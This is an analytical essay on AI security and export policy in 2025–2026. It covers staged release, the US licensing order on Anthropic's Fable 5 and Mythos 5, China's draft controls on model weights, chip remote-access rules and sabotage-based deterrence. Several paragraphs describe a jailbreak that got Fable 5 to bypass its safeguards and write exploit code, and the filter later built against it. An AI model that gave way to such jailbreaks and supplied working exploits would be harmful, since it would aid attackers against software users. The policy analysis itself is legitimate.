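Outsiders know little about how secure the laboratories are, because most of the public evidence comes from the companies themselves. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the measures should stop most criminal groups, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target the company. That standard is roughly SL3, and Anthropic set it almost a year before it had Mythos Preview to protect. Peter Williams, who sold Trenchant's exploits to a Russian broker, was the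 kind of insider it excludes.

Staged release is still useful when security is weak, since most criminals can't steal a model from a well-defended laboratory and would have to wait for access. But the delay is longest for the people with the fewest resources. A foreign intelligence service might not have to wait at all, and it would be careful to hide that it had the model.

### Whether the announcement helped rivals

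Critics argue that public announcements start a race. Once Anthropic said that a model could build sophisticated exploits by itself, every competitor knew that it was possible and that customers and governments would pay attention to whoever did it next. Z.AI let GLM-5.3 practise hacking tasks in training, according to Axios, and then advertised the scores. One of the tests it used was ExploitBench, whose development Anthropic had supported so that researchers could track the danger.

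The timing weakens the strongest version of this argument. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview, so OpenAI must have been well into developing it before the announcement. AISI had estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and competitors could see that trend as well as Anthropic could. Z.AI also says that hacking ability grew faster than it had expected as it scaled up later training, which suggests that some of that ability came along with programming skill.

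Z.AI is a more plausible case of imitation, because it had four months to react and its later training was cheap compared with building a new model. Nobody outside the company can say how much the announcement changed its plans. If the announcement brought GLM-5.3 forward by a month, it cut the buffer from nearly six months to under five. But if Anthropic had stayed silent, organisations outside the project would have had no reason to use the extra month, and Anthropic could hardly have recruited 50 partners in secret for long.

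## Export licences for AI models: the American order of June 2026 and the Chinese draft of October 2026

Anthropic decided for itself who could use Mythos Preview. It released two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the American government took over the decision about who could use them by requiring an export licence before any foreigner could use either one. The order lasted 18 days. In October China drafted licensing rules that would control the weights of advanced models but leave foreigners free to use those models online. Officials in both countries had to fit AI into export laws meant for companies that send something to a customer abroad.

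### The rule that never took effect

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days in office. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also put model weights on the Commerce Department's control list for the first time. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual additions and multiplications). Performing that many would take about four weeks on 100,000 chips that each manage 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

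The rule exempted published weights, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this for leaving most open-source AI outside the controls. The exemption makes sense for a model that anyone can already download, because a licence requirement could no longer restrict access to it. But it also covered the act of publishing. A company needed a licence to send its weights to one laboratory in Beijing, but not to post them online for anyone to download. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one, so each open release that beat the previous best would have exempted some closed models too.

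The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but did not formally do so until November 2026. Nobody ever enforced it. Officials therefore had no working rule on model weights to apply when they decided in June 2026 that a model was too dangerous for foreigners.

### The letter of 12 June

They used an "is informed" letter instead. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. Officials have often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to named customers in China.

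Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic required a licence to export the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order also covered people in the United States on student visas and some of Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying the order.

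Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and switched both models off for everyone that night, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a customer is, but not their nationality. With a few months' notice, the company might have built a system for checking passports, though many customers would have objected to using it.

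### What Amazon's researchers had found

Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger, but David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, did so publicly. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. He said this jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents computers to it. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export law only after it refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents his account alongside Anthropic's.

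Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company had seen the technique identify a few minor, known flaws, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that no leading developer could release a new model if officials applied the same standard to everyone.

Eighteen days later, Anthropic gave a fuller and slightly less reassuring account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. But when Anthropic tried the same demonstration on eight other models, all of them could do it, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

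Those tests are strong evidence that this jailbreak added little to what attackers could already do. They come from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from that conclusion, but a government laboratory could easily repeat them, so inventing the results would have been foolish. Officials may have been more worried about the next jailbreak. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and only the safeguards stop Fable customers from using the hacking skills that Anthropic reserves for selected partners. Anthropic had said that somebody would probably find a *universal* jailbreak eventually, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

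That is a reasonable argument for caution, but it applies to every powerful closed model. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on models of comparable hacking ability. The Defense Department was also already in a dispute with Anthropic, which it had labelled a supply chain risk. Officials did ask OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, which counts somewhat against the theory that they were simply punishing Anthropic, although this was a request and not an order like the one Anthropic received.

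### The terms for switching the models back on

On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations, which could use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list at any time. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

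In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised to let officials test its most capable models before release. President Trump had signed an order on 2 June that made such reviews voluntary, but by the end of the month other developers must have felt less free to refuse them.

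The company had also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The order therefore produced a fix, which was better tested because researchers from CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined both the old and new safeguards. But officials could probably have got most of this without switching off a model for 18 days if they had had an agreed procedure for judging how serious a jailbreak was. War on the Rocks similarly criticises the lack of a trusted, standard way to assess the claim and choose a proportionate remedy.

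The order also hampered defenders, because all of Anthropic's selected partners lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and those not on Lutnick's list lost it for longer. Rozenshtein warned that the foreign employees Anthropic had to lock out might include people it needed to repair the safeguards.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) go further in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* and argue that such a ban shuts most engineers at American laboratories out of their own models, because up to 70 per cent of technical staff were born abroad. This overstates the problem, since many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

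### The competitor that did not need a licence

Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the letter and had published the weights by 16 June. It advertised access without borders, under a licence that lets anyone run the model on their own machines. A day after Z.AI's announcement, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Soon afterwards, a Japanese company promised advanced abilities without the risk of export controls.

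Graylin and Rosenwasser describe all three announcements as responses to the order. The advertising may have been a response, but training a model takes time, so all three models must have been nearly ready when the order was issued. GLM-5.2 was also several months behind the best closed models at hacking, which makes it a poor substitute for Mythos 5. It was a much better substitute for Fable 5 in most customers' work, such as writing ordinary software.

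The order gave European companies that lost access to Fable 5 in June a reason to move their work to a model that no foreign official could switch off, much as the encryption controls had led German banks to use Brokat. Some European lawmakers said the order showed that the EU needed AI of its own. Foreign Policy In Focus's *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. That is a plausible explanation for why the order ended, but Lutnick also got a list of commitments, and he may have ended the order because he had what he wanted.

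Nobody has published figures on how many customers left for good. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open models' share on OpenRouter, which passes requests to many different models, grew from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before the order. OpenRouter users also tend to compare prices, so they are unusually likely to choose a cheap model.

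### Whether using a model online is an export

When a customer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a request, the model runs on a server that Anthropic controls and returns an answer. The weights stay on the server. Whether Commerce had the power to stop this depends on whether anything was exported.

Lutnick cited two provisions. One lets officials impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking ability gave officials some grounds for concern about such exports, but finds no precedent for using the second provision to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

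Rozenshtein distinguishes between controlling the model's weights and controlling its answers. The weights fit export law best, but a control on them would affect almost nobody except Anthropic's foreign staff. Some answers might also count as controlled technology, because the regulations cover information needed to develop a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking those answers. To justify blocking every answer, including recipes and spreadsheets, officials would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the controlled answers from the rest.

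The department's own record counts against the last possibility, that access itself is an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 its officials advised companies that letting a foreigner use software remotely, without handing over the source code or technology, was not an export. Those opinions were still on its website in June. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, and the bill would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

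Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the argument from distillation, which may be the government's best reply. If a foreign company can collect enough of a model's answers to train another model with some of the same abilities, selling it access is a slow way of selling it the technology. The essay answers with a comparison to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. An expert can work backwards from object code to something like the source code, yet the regulations don't treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

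That answer is better as law than as policy, because reverse-engineering object code is laborious, whereas a distiller can collect a model's responses by the million. But the order was a strange way to stop distillation. It shut out hospitals and schools along with the distillers, even though the problem had been fraudulent accounts.

No court decided whether the order exceeded the government's powers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that it did, but dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules also ended without a lasting ruling, after officials backed down. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is still unclear whether weights count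 as speech, but recommends that any licensing scheme include speech protections regardless.

The uncertainty helps the government in one respect, because a company that receives such a letter has to obey it while lawyers dispute it. Mayer Brown points out that officials could make the rules more predictable by publishing technical limits for all developers in a part of the control list reserved for new technology. Companies would then know before a release whether they needed a licence.

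### China's draft

China had been considering its own controls since June. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks led by the Ministry of Commerce with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.AI). The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

In July President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, pointed out that Xi later in the same speech called for security and control. Some observers took the remark about open source as a promise that Chinese models would stay open, but Chinese leaders have long insisted on security and control as well as openness.

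Chinese law prohibits the export of some technologies, requires a licence for those on a restricted list, and requires companies to register contracts for the rest. The government has used the restricted list in disputes with the United States before. In August 2020, when the Trump administration was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, Chinese officials added recommendation algorithms to the list, which gave them a say in any sale.

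The Chinese draft of October 2026, Announcement No. 48, would put the weights of advanced AI models on the restricted list. Meeting any one of three thresholds would be enough for a model to be covered, so the draft would be harder to avoid than the American order, which measures only training operations. Foreigners could still use the models online, and technology that is already public would need no licence. The registration duty is already in force.

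China would therefore control almost the opposite of what the American order controlled.

| Measure | Private transfer of weights abroad | Publication of weights | Foreigners' use of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced | Licence for closed models above 10^26 operations | Exempt | Not covered |
| American order, June 2026 | Licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Did not arise, since Anthropic published neither | Licence |
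| Chinese draft, October 2026 | Licence above any of three thresholds | Exempt once public, first release unclear | Exempt |

The uncertain entry in the table matters most. A new model's weights are not public until Moonshot publishes them, so the exemption for public technology does not obviously apply. On a strict reading, Moonshot would need a licence to upload the weights to an American site such as Hugging Face, because that would send restricted technology abroad. But if it posted them on Alibaba's ModelScope, inside China, they would become public there, and Moonshot could argue that the exemption covered anyone who then copied them abroad.

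If officials adopt the strict reading and also apply it to domestic sites, they will have a veto over most of the world's strongest open models. This would be a more powerful control than anything the United States has tried on weights, because it would apply before the first copy is released. On the looser reading, the draft would mainly govern private deals, such as a Chinese company installing an unpublished model in a customer's data centre in Dubai, and would do almost nothing to limit the spread of hacking ability.

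Chinese companies have a reason to accept the strict version, because the exemption for online access would let them stop giving away their best models and still sell access to them abroad. Foreign hospitals and governments that run Chinese models on their own machines would lose more. They could keep the versions they have, but newer ones would be available only through a service that Beijing could cut off. European politicians complained about this kind of dependence in June. Singapore's government would face this problem, since the country's national model is built on Qwen.

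The draft could also weaken a common argument in Washington, published in Just Security, that shutting down American open-weight development would not slow China but would push governments, universities and start-ups towards Chinese models. The argument is sound if Chinese developers keep publishing their models. If Beijing stops them, American restrictions would send far fewer users to Chinese models, and the two governments could limit the most dangerous open models without needing much trust in each other. But both governments might simply be protecting their own companies, in which case each will make exceptions whenever it sees an advantage.

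### Chips and the data centres abroad

Chips are easier to license than models because they are physical objects. But a Chinese company that can't import the best American chips can still rent them over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule due for publication on 19 November, is meant to stop this.

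The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that the exporter knows will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. A data centre that takes on such a customer after getting its chips needs a licence then. Those already serving such customers must obtain one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face export restrictions later. Computing power for systems that recommend products or videos is exempt, because officials do not consider them a comparable threat. The officials who drafted the rule tied the duty to the chips, which they clearly have power to control, instead of declaring that renting a computer is an export. This avoided much of the legal difficulty that Lutnick's letter ran into.

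Exporters will also need a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a high risk that someone will pass them on. Chips bound for companies with American headquarters are exempt under certain reporting conditions.

The rule could slow the training of new models, which takes tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks. An order that large is hard to hide from a data centre, though a buyer could split it among several companies and use front companies to conceal who is paying. The rule requires data centres to check who owns their customers. Banks make similar checks, with mixed results.

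A limit on "significant" computing power will do little about someone who has downloaded a finished model. Suppose a model uses 40 billion of its weights to produce each token and needs two operations per weight. A million tokens, about as much text as several long novels, would take 8 × 10^16 operations, less than a billionth of the 10^26 that training might take. A criminal who generated a thousand times as much text would still use less than a millionth. Any limit low enough to catch that would also catch nearly every business that uses AI. A few hundred criminals could share one rack of machines, and their electricity bill would not look unusual.

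Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that chip controls slow even the training of models. They write that the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed after three years of tighter restrictions, and that the controls may have pushed Chinese companies to make cheaper, more efficient systems. They also point out that Beijing, to build up Chinese suppliers, has discouraged its laboratories from buying the H200 chips that Washington agreed to sell.

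The gap might have narrowed faster without the controls, so its narrowing does not prove that they failed. The Reuters report on Z.AI's delayed GLM-5.5 also named American chip curbs as a threat to Chinese development. The more serious difficulty for the controls is that later training alone turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3. As more of the dangerous ability comes from this stage, which needs less computing power, a given chip shortage will delay that ability less.

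### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

On the day the American order ended, the director of the CIA, John Ratcliffe, compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. "Superintelligence Strategy", a March 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, had already based a strategy on that comparison. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper combined the nonproliferation measures that Toner criticised with a kind of deterrence between states.

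Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected that a state with *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, might be able to dominate all others. Rivals would act before any state reached that point. They could spy on its AI project, then disrupt the training runs by hacking, and if necessary attack the data centres or power supply. Because every state would know this, none would bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and thought that something like it already existed.

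The threat of sabotage can only work against a project that can be located. A leading training run needs huge buildings, a great deal of electricity and months of work, and its owner has much to lose from an interruption. Someone with a copy of finished weights has none of these vulnerabilities. An attacker would first have to find the holder, who may be a teenager in a country with which the attacker is at peace, and destroying that copy would leave all the others working. The strategy therefore relies on nonproliferation to keep AI from terrorists and criminals, and on sabotage only to restrain states.

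Even between states, a large prize weakens the threat of sabotage. Suppose a government would lose its investment if sabotage succeeded and gain ten times as much if it failed. Going ahead would be worthwhile unless the chance of successful sabotage was above about 91 per cent. The more decisive superintelligence seems, the more reliable the threat has to be. A rival could add other punishments, such as sanctions or military retaliation, but it would then be relying on ordinary deterrence and not on the malfunction.

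A rival would also have to know when to act. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but AI improves gradually, and a company might make a large advance with a better training method in a building it has used for years. A rival that waits for certainty may act too late, while acting on suspicion may mean attacking a commercial data centre that was serving office software. Each side would have reason to hide its best models, and the fear of being too late would encourage early attacks.

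Past sabotage of nuclear programmes delayed them at best. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges by outside estimates, but Iran replaced them. The worm also spread far beyond its target, and researchers around the world analysed it. The bombing of 2025 did more damage but left inspectors unable to account for the enriched uranium. An AI developer that keeps copies of its weights in several places could recover from an attack more easily than Iran did.

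Supporters of the strategy can answer that these dangers exist whether or not anyone writes them down. Powerful states will consider sabotage if they believe a rival is about to gain a permanent advantage, and both sides are safer if they know in advance what would provoke it. Better monitoring could also make mistakes less likely. This is a good argument for talks between the United States and China, but a weak reason to expect the threat of sabotage to work by itself. The strategy also does nothing about the people who used Coruna or who might use GLM-5.3.

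### Where a licence can still act

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A licence needs an applicant whom officials can refuse, and after publication there may be no such person or there may be millions.

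Before a model's weights are published, a licence has to bind only the developer, and it can delay publication without banning it. Officials could let a company sell access to a new model at once but make it wait before publishing the weights, while testers warned software makers about what the model could do. Moonshot waited 12 days with Kimi K3.1 Pro, less time than a typical patch takes to write. If the wait were 90 days and software makers produced a patch in 14, about 14 per cent of machines would still be unprotected at the end of the wait where updates install silently, and about 28 per cent where people have to act. These figures assume that the unprotected share halves every 27 days in the first case and every 41 in the second, the rates used for EternalBlue.

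Only the American and Chinese governments could impose such a wait on most of the leading developers. China would just need to interpret its draft strictly, but the United States would have to drop the exemption for publishing that it has kept since 2000, and would probably face another free-speech lawsuit like Bernstein v. United States.
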